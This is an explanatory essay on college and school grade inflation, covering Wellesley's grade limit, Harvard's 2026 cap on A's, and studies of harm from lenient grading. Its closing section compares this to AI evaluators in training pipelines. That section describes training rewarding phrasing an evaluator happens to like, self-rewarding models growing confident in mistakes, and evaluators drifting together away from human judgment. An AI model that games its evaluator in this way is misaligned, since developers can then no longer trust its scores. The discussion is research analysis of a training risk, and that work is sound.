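Bar and Zussman's model shows how telling students the median grade in each course can raise a college's average even if no instructor changes her grading. In their numerical example, converted here to a four-point scale, a lenient course has a median of 3.5 and a strict one 2.5. Students who don't know the medians choose by interest alone, so half take each course and the average grade is 3.0. If all students know the medians, about 65 percent choose the lenient course and the average rises to about 3.15. The weakest students are the most tempted to switch. The strongest student would get the top grade in either course, so she still chooses by interest.

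The enrollment data support the two-instructor game's assumption that lenient grading attracts students, and show that the size of this effect depends on how much students know about grading. But the data can't show how much of Cornell's grade increase came from students switching courses. Grades were also rising at other universities, and strict instructors at Cornell could look up the medians and may have relaxed their grading, as they did at Occidental. Bar and Zussman say only that students' choices "may have contributed" to inflation. Cornell's first decade with the policy also wasn't a fair test of it, because the medians were supposed to appear on transcripts for employers to see, and they didn't.

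### Wellesley's limit on course averages

In fall 2004, Wellesley, a selective women's college near Boston, set a limit of 3.33, or a B-plus, on the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least 10 students. An instructor with an unusually good class could write to the administration to justify a higher average. The college reported each department's grades to the faculty, so colleagues could see which departments were exceeding the limit.

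*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) had a better comparison than the Cornell research did. Economics and most of the sciences already graded below the 3.33 limit, so only the humanities and the other social sciences had to change. The paper used transcripts from 1998 to 2008 to compare these high-grading departments with the rest, before and after the limit. Every student had to take courses in both groups, so the researchers could also compare grades earned by the same students.

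| Outcome | Change in high-grading departments, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Average grade | down 0.17 points |
| Share of straight A's | down 14 percentage points |
| Share of B-pluses, B's and B-minuses | up 17 percentage points |
| Enrollment in courses under the limit | down about 19 percent |
| Number of majors | down about 30 percent |
| Students who "strongly recommend" the instructor | down 5 percentage points |

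Grades fell immediately. The share of straight A's in the high-grading departments roughly halved, from about 29 percent. An instructor could have kept more A's by giving a few students very low grades. In a class of 12, for example, nine A's and three D-pluses average just under 3.33. Butcher and colleagues found no sign of this, since the share of grades at C-minus or below barely changed. Instructors mostly replaced A's with B's, which suggests they could still see differences in quality that their old grades had hidden.

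The departments that lowered their grades lost enrollment. The 19 percent figure somewhat exaggerates their loss, because a student who leaves history for economics lowers one group's enrollment and raises the other's. If the two groups were the same size, about 9 percent of the students moving from one to the other would produce a 19 percent difference. Advanced courses, which were exempt from the limit, showed no such shift, so the limit is a more likely cause than a general loss of interest in the humanities. Students mostly moved among the social sciences. Economics gained majors, the other social sciences lost them, and the humanities' share of majors stayed about the same.

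Instructors' ratings also fell, by 0.11 on a four-point scale. The share of students who did not recommend their instructor rose from about 5 percent to just over 7 percent. This is better evidence that lower grades reduce ratings than a correlation between the two, because the college forced the change in grading. If the effect is proportional, grading a full notch lower would reduce an instructor's rating by about 0.2 points. But students knew about the policy, and some may have given lower ratings because it annoyed them.

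Grades also fell unevenly, by about 0.36 points for Black students and 0.33 for students with the lowest scores on a test of quantitative reasoning. Butcher and colleagues think compression may explain this. When nearly everyone gets an A or A-minus, the students with the weakest A-minuses would drop the most once grades spread out again. They also mention that greater pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse.

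Wellesley's experience mostly supports the incentive view, since strict grading had real drawbacks and instructors accepted them once their colleagues had to grade strictly too. It is less informative about norms. From spring 2006, averages in the high-grading departments rose slightly above the limit, so a couple of years of lower grades hadn't removed the upward pressure. But the data end in 2008, while the limit was still in force, so they can't show whether instructors would have kept grading more strictly without it.

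### Softer limits at Princeton and Yale

From 2004 to 2014, Princeton asked its departments to give no more than 35 percent of their grades in the A range, which includes A-minuses. The Daily Princetonian (2012) reported that David Dobkin, the dean of the faculty, said the aim was to level grading across departments.

Stuart Shieber, the computer scientist who chaired Harvard's subcommittee on grading, thinks Princeton's design was flawed. In *On the urgency of reining in A’s*, an interview published by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he points out that the target applied to a whole department's running average over several years. In his view that made it "more of an exhortation" than a cap. If a department has 10 classes of equal size and one professor gives 80 percent A's, the other nine classes have to average 30 percent to keep the department at 35 percent. Her students are grateful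 to her, while her colleagues have to grade more strictly to offset her A's.

A Princeton faculty committee concluded in 2014 that people too often mistook the targets for quotas and that the targets added to students' stress. The faculty dropped them. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist on Shieber's subcommittee, doubts that Princeton students were sabotaging one another. He thinks they felt they couldn't get the grades they wanted or deserved.

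If ten years of targets had changed what Princeton's instructors considered normal, grades should have stayed fairly low afterwards. Alisha Holland, who moved from Princeton to Harvard in 2019, remembers that A-minuses were common at Princeton and that the median may have been a B-plus. She was shocked to learn that Harvard students would be "heartbroken" by an A-minus. Her account is consistent with a lasting norm, but it is one professor's memory of her own grading. Princeton hasn't joined the recent reforms. The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026) reported in September that most of Princeton's peers were acting on grade inflation.

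Yale has relied mostly on persuasion. Yale Alumni Magazine notes that grades there stayed level through the 1970s, at about 40 percent A's and A-minuses, even though Yale had begun using student evaluations. This is evidence against the view that evaluations alone raise grades. The magazine suggests instead that inflation "may feed on secrecy", because grades began climbing again around 1982, when Yale stopped sending faculty an annual report on each department's grades. But grades began rising nationally at nearly the same time, which a change at Yale can't explain.

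By spring 2012, 62 percent of grades at Yale were in the A range. The Daily Princetonian (2013) reported that a Yale committee had proposed a 100-point scale, with guidelines suggesting that 35 percent of scores be 90 or above and 40 percent be in the 80s. According to Yale Daily News' *Faculty and administration raise alarm on grade inflation*, the faculty rejected both the scale and the guidelines, even though the guidelines weren't mandatory. In 2014 an administrator asked the faculty to make sure that "grades rise no further". By 2022-23, nearly 79 percent of grades were A's or A-minuses.

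### Harvard's grades before the cap

Urging faculty to give lower grades seems to have worked better at Harvard, at least for one semester. A's made up 60.2 percent of grades before Claybaugh's report of October 2025 and 53.4 percent that fall. The drop reversed about a third of the previous decade's rise, although Harvard had no cap yet. On a smaller scale, grades in Wellesley's high-grading departments also dipped in fall 2003, while the faculty was still debating its limit.

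The report didn't change how Harvard evaluates instructors or distributes teaching jobs. It may have led instructors who wanted to give a B-plus to expect that others would too, which would support the idea that reluctance to stand out keeps grades high. But instructors also knew that the dean was paying attention, and they faced pressure from outside Harvard. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump had pushed to tie federal funding to changes in grading.

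Not every department became stricter. In philosophy, the share of A's rose again in 2025-26, according to Rinard's figures. Greene, quoted by the New England News Collaborative (2026), calls grading "kind of a one-way ratchet" that is hard to reverse. The lower grades in fall 2025 are a small exception, but one semester is too short to tell whether they would have lasted.

### How Harvard's cap works

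In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in each course to 20 percent of the students plus four. The rule takes effect in fall 2027 and places no limit on A-minuses. In a class of n students, the largest permitted share of A's is

0.2 + 4/n

up to a maximum of 1.

| Students in the class | Maximum number of A's | Maximum share of A's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
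| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

A seminar of 10 can therefore still give A's at about the rate Harvard as a whole did in 2025, but a lecture course of 100 that gave 60 A's will be limited to 24. Because Harvard teaches many small classes, Holland expects A's to make up about 30 to 35 percent of grades across the college, close to their share in 2010.

The cap makes an A harder to earn in an unusually strong class. Suppose 24 students in a lecture course of 100 typically do work that deserves an A, and one year 40 do. The instructor can give only 24 A's, so 16 students get an A-minus or lower for work that would have earned an A the year before. In the equation g = q − s(t), the quality of the work, q, went up and the cap forced the standard, s(t), up with it. In a weak year, when only 10 students deserve an A, the instructor may give just 10, but the cap also allows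 24. If she uses her full allowance every year, the share of A's stays constant while the standard moves with the strength of the class.

By chance alone, some classes will have more students doing A work than the limit allows. If each student independently has a one-in-five chance of doing A work, this will happen in about 13 percent of classes of 100, but in fewer than one in a thousand classes of 10. It is so rare in small classes mainly because the limit includes four extra A's. Strong students often choose the same courses, though, so a course like Mathematics 55 could exceed its limit every year.

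Instructors can avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Harvard's *Revisions to Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* (2026) requires them to petition before course registration, when they can't yet know how good the class will be. The faculty also rejected a "satisfactory-plus" grade, by 364 votes to 292, so instructors who opt out have no official way to recognize outstanding work.

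### A common distribution or a common standard

Critics say the cap limits how many A's instructors can give but doesn't set a standard for earning one. Instructors of two 100-student courses could each give 24 A's and require very different work for them. The subcommittee deliberately chose not to define what an A requires. Harvard's handbook reserves the A for "extraordinary distinction", and Shieber says instructors should decide for themselves what the phrase means.

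Instructors may also adjust their assessments until the right number of students do well. Rinard, who voted for the cap, is redesigning the exams in her course on happiness so that no more students get top marks than the cap allows, while everyone who does excellent work can still get an A-minus. This could make the course more demanding, but she has to set the standard to fit the number of A's, which is what critics of quotas dislike.

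Some other objections concern how students will treat one another. Richard Thomas, a Harvard classicist, told Harvard Magazine (*Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*) that a class of 20 or fewer should involve collaborative learning, and that an imposed outcome will probably "breed cut-throat competition". Stephanie Burt, an English professor who supported the cap, conceded that it could discourage collaboration in courses that rely on group work. Greene argues instead that students who can't all get A's have more reason to form study groups.

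Both effects are possible. A study group helps its members compete against everyone outside it. But a student who helps a classmate just below the cutoff could lose her own A, especially in a course of 20, where only eight As are available. In a lecture course, a single classmate matters much less. Neither Thomas nor Greene has data on how often students would withhold help.

Supporters of the cap reply that instructors already know a better standard but would be penalized for applying it alone. Shieber says that if he gave the grades he gave even 10 years ago, his enrollments would drop, with little effect on grade inflation. Holland describes a teaching fellow who graded according to the handbook and got poor evaluations and many complaints. Steven Pinker, another Harvard psychologist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that grade inflation had forced a "race to the bottom" in which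 professors who didn't inflate grades lost enrollments. In the two-instructor game, a cap removes the lenient option for both players, so neither loses students to the other by being strict. Harvard Magazine's *Faculty Set to Vote on Grade Inflation Proposal* reports Holland saying before the vote that junior faculty had felt "relief" at "having cover to give the grades they wanted to give".

These professors advocate for the cap, but Holland offers evidence that is harder to dismiss. Her department still grades senior theses by the rubric as written, and many students cry when they get their results. If professors had forgotten what extraordinary work looks like, they would presumably be lenient with theses too. Like the employers who rated freelancers honestly in private, they seem to have kept a stricter standard than the one they normally use.

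The argument about collective action shows why instructors need to act together, but it doesn't show that they need a quota. They could agree on a common standard instead, perhaps by grading the same sample papers and discussing where they disagree. But a standard is harder to enforce than a quota. A dean can count the A's in a course, but someone has to reread the papers to find out whether an instructor has relaxed her standard. Wellesley's limit, which the college could check, lowered grades at once. Yale's appeal in 2014, which depended on goodwill, doesn't seem to have stopped grades there from rising. Harvard's cap depends only on the number of A's, which makes it easy to enforce but also means that it can't guarantee a standard.

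### Percentile rank

The faculty also voted 498 to 157 to stop using GPA to award internal honors and prizes. Harvard will use an average percentile rank instead, which reflects how a student did relative to her classmates in each course. The ranking won't appear on transcripts. Shieber considers it unfair to award honors by GPA when so many GPAs are close to 4.0.

A ranking discourages students from seeking out easy A's because an A gives a lower percentile when more of the class gets one. Suppose that students who tie share the middle position of their group, a common convention. If 60 students in a class of 100 get A's, each gets a percentile of 70. If only 24 get A's, each gets 88. A student competing for honors therefore gains nothing from lenient grading itself.

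The ranking is also meant to offset an advantage that the cap gives to small classes. An A is easier to get in a seminar of 10, where six students can have one, but if all six are given, each counts as a percentile of only 70. Greene hopes the two effects will cancel out, so that students choose courses out of interest.

Percentile rank also has weaknesses. A student who takes Mathematics 55 will rank lower than she would in an easier course, because her classmates are better. And under the convention used here, the average percentile in every course is 50, however good or bad the work is. Grade inflation will therefore not affect honors, but the rankings will not show whether this year's students are better than last year's. Employers will still see letter grades, so students who care more about jobs than honors will still have a reason to look for lenient courses.

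### What the cap could test

The cap has no results yet, and its effect will be hard to measure. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that Claybaugh urged faculty to follow the limit in fall 2026, a year early. Some performance-based courses are replacing what the article calls "vibes-based" grading with more concrete measures, and others may drop letter grades. If grades fall before 2027, comparing the years just before and after the cap will understate its effect. If the courses that would have given the most A's stop giving letter grades, the same comparison will overstate how much stricter instructors have become.

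The number of A's is bound to fall in large courses that had been exceeding the limit, so the drop will do little to explain why grades rose. The share of A-minuses will be more useful. A class of 100 could get 24 A's and 76 A-minuses without breaking the rule, for an average of 3.75 (Harvard counts an A-minus as 3.67). If instructors are mainly trying to please students, A-minuses should increase and replace B's. If they mainly wanted permission to grade strictly, they should give more B's as well. Pinker would like Harvard to cap A-minuses too. The Office of Undergraduate Education will review the policy after three years. Keeping a sample of papers from before 2027 would let outside graders check whether an A has come to require better work.

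Some Harvard students also worry about Harvard acting alone. At a meeting described in Harvard Magazine's *A Cap on A's at Harvard?*, they asked whether lower GPAs would hurt them with employers and graduate schools that compare raw averages across the Ivy League. In Chan and colleagues' model, when one college grades honestly, inflation becomes less attractive to others, so Harvard's cap might put some pressure on other colleges to follow. The dean of Yale College, Pericles Lewis, has said he doesn't want "an A at Yale to be seen as a lesser A".

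Yale hasn't yet followed Harvard. In April 2026, a committee on public trust in higher education urged the faculty to "grade like we mean it", and its report raised the idea of a target mean GPA of 3.0, which is much stricter than Harvard's rule. In mid-November, The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026) still described a cap on A's at Yale as a proposal. Opponents of the cap were making the same argument about competition that Thomas had made at Harvard.

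## Whether higher grades do harm

Colleges that cap A's assume that inflated grades do harm, but some people doubt it. Suppose every college lowered its standard for each grade by the same amount, and everyone who reads transcripts knew about it. An employer who used to look for a B-plus would now look for an A-minus and hire the same people. On this view, inflation mostly relabels grades. Standards may have fallen, as the reused science finals suggest, but little is lost if readers know the new scale and students stay in the same order.

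### Reading grades on a new scale

Lindsay (2014), a critic of grade inflation, quotes Harvey Mansfield as saying that his Harvard colleagues told him to "recalibrate" and read a B-plus as a C. Mansfield objected that grades had become too crowded at the top for this to work.

Evangeleen Pattison, Eric Grodsky and Chandra Muller made a similar argument with data in 2013. In their analysis, covered by Inside Higher Ed, college grades predicted careers about as well for the class of 1992 as for the class of 1972. They measure a grade's value by what it predicts, so in their view a higher average does not by itself make grades less valuable. When Rojstaczer disputed their finding that GPAs had fallen, they rechecked the numbers and stood by them. Pattison explained that averages depend heavily on which students researchers count. Their study, for example, covered only four-year colleges and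 included students whom an earlier study had left out for completing too few credits.

The dispute matters for the relabelling argument. If the study's figures are right, college grades kept their predictive power while falling, and that result is weak evidence of what inflation would have done. If the figures are wrong, the results about careers are doubtful too, because they rely on the same transcripts. High school grades did rise in the study's data, with little or no overall loss of predictive power. But the average high school GPA was still below 3.0 in the early 1990s, so grades had plenty of room to rise without bunching at the top.

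Recalibrating also requires knowing how each college grades. *Optimal Grading* (Zubrickas, 2014) models a teacher who wants students to learn and students who want to impress employers. Under certain conditions, grades can reveal every student's ability if employers can see the grading rule. When employers can't see it, the teacher's best policy can produce the inflated and compressed grades we see in practice. Real employers are closer to the second situation. Someone comparing a Harvard transcript with one from a college where grades rose by the usual tenth of a point per decade needs a different conversion for each, and neither transcript includes one.

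### Room at the top

Even an employer who knows exactly how far standards have fallen can't always recover the old grades. In this invented example, the standard falls by 0.6 points for everyone.

| Student | Original grade | New grade, no maximum | New grade, maximum of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Ben | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Cal | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Dee | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
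| Eli | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

If grades have no maximum, the employer can recover every original grade by subtracting 0.6. With a maximum of 4.0, subtracting 0.6 gives Ana, Ben and Cal 3.4 each, which is right only for Cal. The employer could rank all ten possible pairs of students by their original grades but can rank only seven by the new ones, and no conversion can restore the other three. If the standard falls by another 0.6, all five students have a 4.0 and the employer can't rank any of them by grade.

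Dee and Eli lose nothing in the first round. The relabelling argument therefore works well for the lower part of the scale but fails at the top, so it defends a college with an average GPA of 3.15 much better than one where 60 percent of grades are A's. *Dynamic Estimation of the Incentive Schemes and Signalling Costs of Grade Inflation* gives the example of a 4.0 that used to put a student in the top 5 percent and now puts her in the top 10 percent. An employer who understands this isn't fooled, but he has twice as many candidates with perfect grades and must choose among them some other way.

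Students lose information too. *Graduate grade inflation at a U.S. research-intensive university*, a study of 22 years of grades, points out that when strong and mediocre students both get a 4.0, grades stop giving students feedback about their progress. A mediocre student with a 4.0 may be worse off than an employer, who can still assess her ability in an interview.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that the public can learn more about quality when certifiers report only "Pass" instead of an exact score, such as 73 out of 100. The producer of a middling product gains more from a "Pass" than from a published 73, so more producers apply, which can make up for the less precise results. This argument applies when certification is voluntary. Students have some choice, since they can avoid a hard elective or leave their GPA off a résumé, but a college doesn't need to inflate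 its grades to get students to accept a transcript.

A column on VoxEU argues instead that colleges may invest more in education when grades are less informative, which could leave employers better off. Presumably a college's reputation matters more when employers can't learn much from its grades. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither shows that the present amount of compression is useful.

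### Employers and prior beliefs

Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026), in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, tested how people read compressed and inflated grades. They gave 200 college students and recent graduates a math test, then recruited 926 Americans online to act as hiring managers. Each manager saw nine candidates whose profiles differed only in gender and grade. Some managers saw grades on a nine-step scale from C-minus to A-plus, while others saw the same test results on a three-step scale, either from B-minus to B-plus or from A-minus to A-plus. The managers first used SAT scores to state how good at math they expected candidates to be. They then estimated each candidate's test score and set a wage, earning a bigger bonus the closer the wage came to the candidate's true ability.

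The theory behind the experiment treats the wage as a weighted average of what the grade suggests and what the manager already believed:

wage = k × (ability suggested by the grade) + (1 − k) × (prior belief)

k = σ²(prior) / (σ²(prior) + σ²(grade))

Here σ²(prior) is the manager's uncertainty before seeing the grade, and σ²(grade) is the uncertainty in judging ability from the grade. Suppose a manager expects a score of 500 and sees a grade that suggests 600. If the two uncertainties are equal, k is one half and she settles on 550. If a coarser scale makes σ²(grade) three times as large as σ²(prior), k falls to one quarter and she settles on 525.

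The managers did rely more on their prior beliefs when grades were coarse, and the wages they set matched candidates' ability less well. Managers who expected more of candidates also read the same letter as a sign of a higher test score, and this tendency more than doubled on the three-step scales. But the managers still gave the grade about 75 percent of the weight, although under the theory they should have relied mostly on their priors.

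Relying on prior beliefs can lead to discrimination. Across all managers, coarser grades did not significantly widen the pay gap between men and women. But among the quarter of managers whose beliefs most favored men, the gap was small and insignificant on the nine-step scale but grew to about 45 SAT points when all grades were in the A range. Managers whose beliefs favored women showed the opposite bias, which also grew.

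The comparison between the two three-step scales tests relabelling directly, because the only difference is whether the letters are B's or A's. The managers seemed to understand that the scales were equivalent, since they gave nearly the same estimates of the test scores needed for each step on both. Yet they estimated higher scores for the candidates with A's and offered them higher wages. So people can know the new scale and still misread the grades on it.

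Real employers might do better than the participants, who were members of the public judging a single test, because recruiters see many transcripts and can find out how their hires perform. Pu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which inflated grades raised graduates' earnings at first, but the advantage faded as employers learned what the graduates could do. Compression would still be a problem for an employer who adjusted perfectly for inflation.

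### How to measure a lenient teacher

Higher grades could also harm students by leading them to learn less. If an A takes less work, a student may do less. Kohn and others argue instead that tough standards can discourage students and make them give up. Both effects could occur, in different students or at different grades. A student who expects a B may stop studying once a B is easy to get, while a student on the verge of failing may stay in school because her teacher lets her pass.

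Denning and colleagues measured two kinds of leniency in their 2026 study of high school teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland. Average leniency is how much higher a teacher grades than one would expect from her students' records. Leniency at the pass mark is how much more often than expected she gives a D or better instead of an F. The pass mark needs its own measure because students who fail have to repeat the class.

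In simplified form, their equation for a student's grade is

grade = test score + last year's grade + last year's test scores + other characteristics + teacher's leniency

with a weight on each of the student's characteristics. If students with certain records usually average 2.5, and one teacher's students with those records average 2.8, her leniency is 0.3. For the pass mark, the researchers replaced the grade with a 1 for passing and a 0 for failing.

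A strong class could make its teacher look lenient and also do well later, which would confuse the results. The researchers therefore estimated a teacher's leniency in a given year, such as 2010, from her grading in other years. These estimates predicted the grades she gave in 2010 almost one for one, which suggests that leniency is a fairly stable habit.

The two habits often go together, but not always. Their correlation was 0.86 in Los Angeles, where students failed 32 percent of math courses and 21 percent of English courses. It was only 0.36 in Maryland, where hardly anyone fails.

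### What happened to the students

The table shows what happened to students whose math and English teachers were, taken together, one standard deviation more lenient for one year.

| Outcome | More lenient on average | More lenient at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's math score, Los Angeles | down 0.024 standard deviations | no clear effect |
| Next year's English score, Los Angeles | down 0.021 standard deviations | no clear effect |
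| Next year's math score, Maryland | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Next year's English score, Maryland | down 0.008 standard deviations | no clear effect |
| Finishing high school within five years, Los Angeles | down 0.8 percentage points | up 0.5 points |
| Finishing high school within five years, Maryland | down 0.1 percentage points | up 0.2 points |
| In college a year after high school, Maryland | down 0.6 percentage points | no clear effect |
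| Bachelor's degree within six years, Maryland | no clear effect | down 0.3 points |
| Annual earnings six years after high school, Maryland | down $145 | no clear effect |

The effects on test scores are small. A fall of 0.024 standard deviations would move a median student down about one percentile. In math, having a teacher who is one standard deviation better at raising test scores has an effect about five times as large. Students with above-average and below-average grades lost similar amounts on later tests, so the harm extended beyond top students who could get an A with little effort.

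Leniency at the pass mark mostly helped students finish high school. Students were 1.2 percentage points less likely to repeat a grade in Los Angeles and 0.4 points less likely in Maryland. Graduation rose 0.5 points in Los Angeles, but that result is only weakly significant. Afterwards, these students were slightly more likely to enroll in a two-year college and slightly less likely to complete a bachelor's degree. They also earned a little more for about three years, and then the difference faded. The same teacher can do both harm and good, so the effect of lenient grading depends on which grades she raises.

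Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher who is one standard deviation more lenient on average reduces her students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year she teaches, or about $2,300 per student. They start from an average loss of about 0.9 percent of earnings in the first six years after high school. They multiply this by $522,000, an estimate of the present value of a student's lifetime earnings, and by 92 students. Then they divide by two, because the 0.9 percent is the effect of two teachers.

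The lifetime estimate of $213,872 assumes that the percentage loss lasts for an entire career, which the data can't show. The estimated loss is about 1.1 percent of earnings in the first year, 0.5 percent in the seventh and 0.1 percent in the eighth, and the last two are not statistically significant. If the long-run loss were 0.1 percent, the same calculation would give about $24,000. By the seventh year, however, about 70 percent of the sample is missing, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting loss of 0.9 percent. The evidence for harm in the first few years is much stronger than the evidence for the lifetime total.

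### What else could explain the harm

The study compares students who had different teachers but were in the same school system and had similar grades, test scores, absences and suspensions. It treats their assignment to lenient or strict teachers as random. But a counselor might steer unmotivated students towards lenient teachers, and those students might have done badly anyway.

To check whether lenient teachers got students with better or worse prospects, the researchers looked at records from two years earlier, which they hadn't used to estimate leniency. Once they accounted for the more recent records, the older ones showed almost no sign of this. Adding race, gender and family income in Maryland also changed little. These checks are reassuring, but they can't detect differences that never appear in a school's records, such as a student's sudden loss of interest.

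A lenient teacher might also be a worse teacher. The more lenient teachers in both places tended to be worse at raising test scores, so the researchers compared teachers who were equally good at this. In a presentation of the study, Denning and colleagues report that without this adjustment, the estimated effect of leniency on the next year's math scores in Los Angeles is −0.053 standard deviations, more than twice as large as the adjusted estimate. If their measure of teaching quality misses something, some of the remaining harm may come from poor teaching.

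*Making the Grade* (Gershenson, Holt and Tyner, 2022) found a larger effect among 365,004 Algebra I students in North Carolina, but it has a similar problem. Students whose teachers were one standard deviation stricter scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on the state's algebra exam, and some of the benefit persisted in later math courses. The study's strength is that it compared students in the same school, grade and year. But it counted a teacher as strict if her students scored high on the exam relative to the grades she gave them, so a superb teacher who grades on a curve would look strict. Denning and colleagues found that this measure was closely related to how good teachers were at raising test scores, so part of the 0.09 is probably due to good teaching.

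Randomly assigning students to instructors would resolve much of this uncertainty. Denning and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the U.S. Naval Academy, which assigns them this way. There, too, students whose instructors gave higher grades tended to do worse in follow-on courses.

Students may still be right to want higher grades. Denning and colleagues also cite evidence that students who get a higher GPA by chance benefit in the long run. A lucky grade improves a student's transcript without affecting how she studied for it. Lenient grading also improves transcripts, but students who expect it may study less.

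### Study time

Babcock (2010), in *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation*, tested whether students study less in classes where expected grades are higher. He used course evaluations from 12 academic quarters at the University of California, San Diego, in which students reported their study time and expected grade. He estimated that, for the same course and instructor, students would study about 50 percent less when the average expected grade was an A than when it was a C.

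The pattern in *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation* seems to come mainly from the grades a student's classmates expected, and less from the grade the student expected. This makes sense if students respond to how easy a course is. One student may expect an A because she is talented, but when nearly everyone expects one, the course is probably easy.

Studying more should also raise the grades a class expects, so Babcock thinks the estimate is, if anything, too small. But an instructor might assign harder material one quarter, leading students to study more and expect lower grades. They would then be studying more because the course was harder, even if the instructor's standard for an A had stayed the same.

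The 50 percent figure also describes a difference of two letter grades, far more than most students would notice from one year to the next. If the effect is proportional, the 0.35-point rise in college GPAs since the mid-1980s would reduce study time by about a tenth. According to Babcock, American students' study time fell by almost half between the 1960s and the 2000s. The jump in grades in the 1960s might explain some more of that fall, but probably not most of it.

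At Harvard, students reported studying more for each course even as A's became more common. This shows that other influences on effort can outweigh grades, but it doesn't refute Babcock, since students might have studied even more under stricter grading.

### One lenient teacher and a lenient system

None of these studies measures what happens when grading standards fall across a whole country. Denning and colleagues compare teachers with one another, which leaves out any decline in standards that the teachers share. They say that their study doesn't directly address the change in grading over time, and they leave the wider effects of grade inflation to future work. Multiplying $213,872 by the number of American teachers would therefore not give the national cost of grade inflation.

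The national cost could be smaller than such a calculation implies. A student who learns less from a lenient teacher may lose a college place or a job to a classmate who had a strict one. Her loss appears in the study as harm, although the classmate gains the place or job. If everyone learns slightly less, the same number of college places and many of the same jobs are still available. The country loses the value of the lost learning, but not the value of places that went to someone else.

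The harm could also be larger. A student with one lenient teacher can spend the time she saves on a stricter course and learn more there. If every course is lenient, she doesn't have that option, and she may never develop the habits a demanding teacher would have taught her.

Whether higher grades reduce student effort depends largely on whether colleges and employers raise their cutoffs. If a selective college once expected a 3.5 and now expects a 3.8, an applicant may have to work as hard as before, and the relabelling argument holds for effort as well as information. But the college can't ask for more than a 4.0. Once many applicants have perfect grades, studying more can't set a student apart through her grades, though it might through test scores or essays.

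The closest evidence on a wider change comes from North Carolina, which revised its grading policy statewide. A 2023 study cited by Denning and colleagues found that the higher grades reduced attendance and, for some students, ACT scores. This suggests that lenient grading can reduce effort even when it applies to a whole state at once. But students there were still competing with applicants from other states, and a single policy change differs from forty years of gradual drift.

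## Whether the comparison with AI evaluators holds

A school system's grading standards can fall when graders feel some pressure to be generous and learn what is normal from earlier grades. AI evaluators could drift the same way only if both conditions hold somewhere in the process that produces them.

### From one evaluator to the next

Suppose a developer wants a model that writes good essays, a task with no answer key. An evaluator pipeline for this might have five steps:

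1. The current model writes several essays on each of many topics.
2. An AI evaluator scores the essays.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it writes more essays like the ones that scored well.
4. The developer builds the next evaluator, perhaps by training it on the old evaluator's scores, or by simply telling the new model to act as a judge.
5. The new evaluator scores the new model's essays, and the cycle repeats.

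Step 3 adds optimization pressure, and it might reward a better argument or just phrasing that the evaluator happens to like. The pressure increases if the developer compares several trained models and keeps the one with the highest score.

The standard can pass from one evaluator to the next at step 4. This is much less likely if the developer trains each evaluator on fresh human grades, or accepts only new evaluators that do well on a fixed set of correct judgments.

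In the shortest pipeline, a single model both writes the answers and judges them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical defense of this kind of training, analyzes a version in which the score is the log of the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

score of answer y to question x = log π(y | x)

Suppose the model answers a question with A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. A scores −0.51 and B scores −0.92, so training favors A. If A's probability rises to 90 percent, its score in the next round is −0.11, even though the answer is the same. The average score of the model's answers rises from −0.67 to −0.33.

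This is useful training if A is the better answer, but if A is worse, the model becomes more confident in a mistake while its scores improve. However, B's score falls to −2.30, so the evaluator now favors what the model already tended to do more strongly, rather than being more lenient in general.

### The case for the comparison

The pressure acts mainly on the grader in schools, but mainly on the work in a pipeline. It can still reach the evaluator at step 4, because outputs that training has shaped to score well with one evaluator are used to train the next one.

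Developers have a good reason to let an evaluator adjust to the model it evaluates. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), researchers alternated between training an evaluator, which writes scoring criteria, and training the model it supervises. The evaluator improved more when it trained on the current model's responses, and training on an older model's responses could make it worse. An evaluator that never sees new work may therefore become a poor judge of it. But *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that an evaluator that keeps adjusting to a system's own outputs may become more permissive, though it presents this as a risk, not a finding.

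AI evaluators could also inherit standards much faster than teachers do. A faculty takes decades to replace itself, while some recent experiments with AI judges run through four or five rounds of training.

AI evaluators, like human graders, can agree with one another while their standards shift together, and two evaluators that learned from the same predecessor will tend to share its habits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term "meta-evaluation drift" for the risk that models judging other models' judgments will become more consistent with one another while moving away from human judgment. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

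In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Each group's average ratings were highly reliable on every scale, but the two groups agreed less with each other, and how much they agreed depended on the scale. A developer who checked only whether the models agreed among themselves would have missed this. The study shows that raters can agree among themselves while their standards differ from another group's. It compares scales rather than dates, so it doesn't show that the models' standards were changing.

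### The case against

Developers can freeze an AI evaluator, which a university cannot do with its faculty. *JET* (2026), for example, refined a judge on labelled examples, then froze its code and parameters before using it on new tasks. Developers who keep old evaluators can also rescore old work to distinguish changes in the evaluator from changes in the work. But many developers rent their evaluators from a provider, which decides how long each version stays available.

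An AI evaluator also has no career to protect. The nearest equivalent is that developers choose which evaluators to keep, and they may not choose the most accurate. *EvoLM* (2026) trained models with frozen judges of different sizes, using one judge for each model. On a test of judging, accuracy rose from 34.0 percent for the smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 62.3 percent for one with 14 billion. But a judge with 1.7 billion parameters produced the best model, which averaged 69.3 percent across a set of benchmarks. The larger judges produced models that averaged between 66.5 and 69.0 percent.

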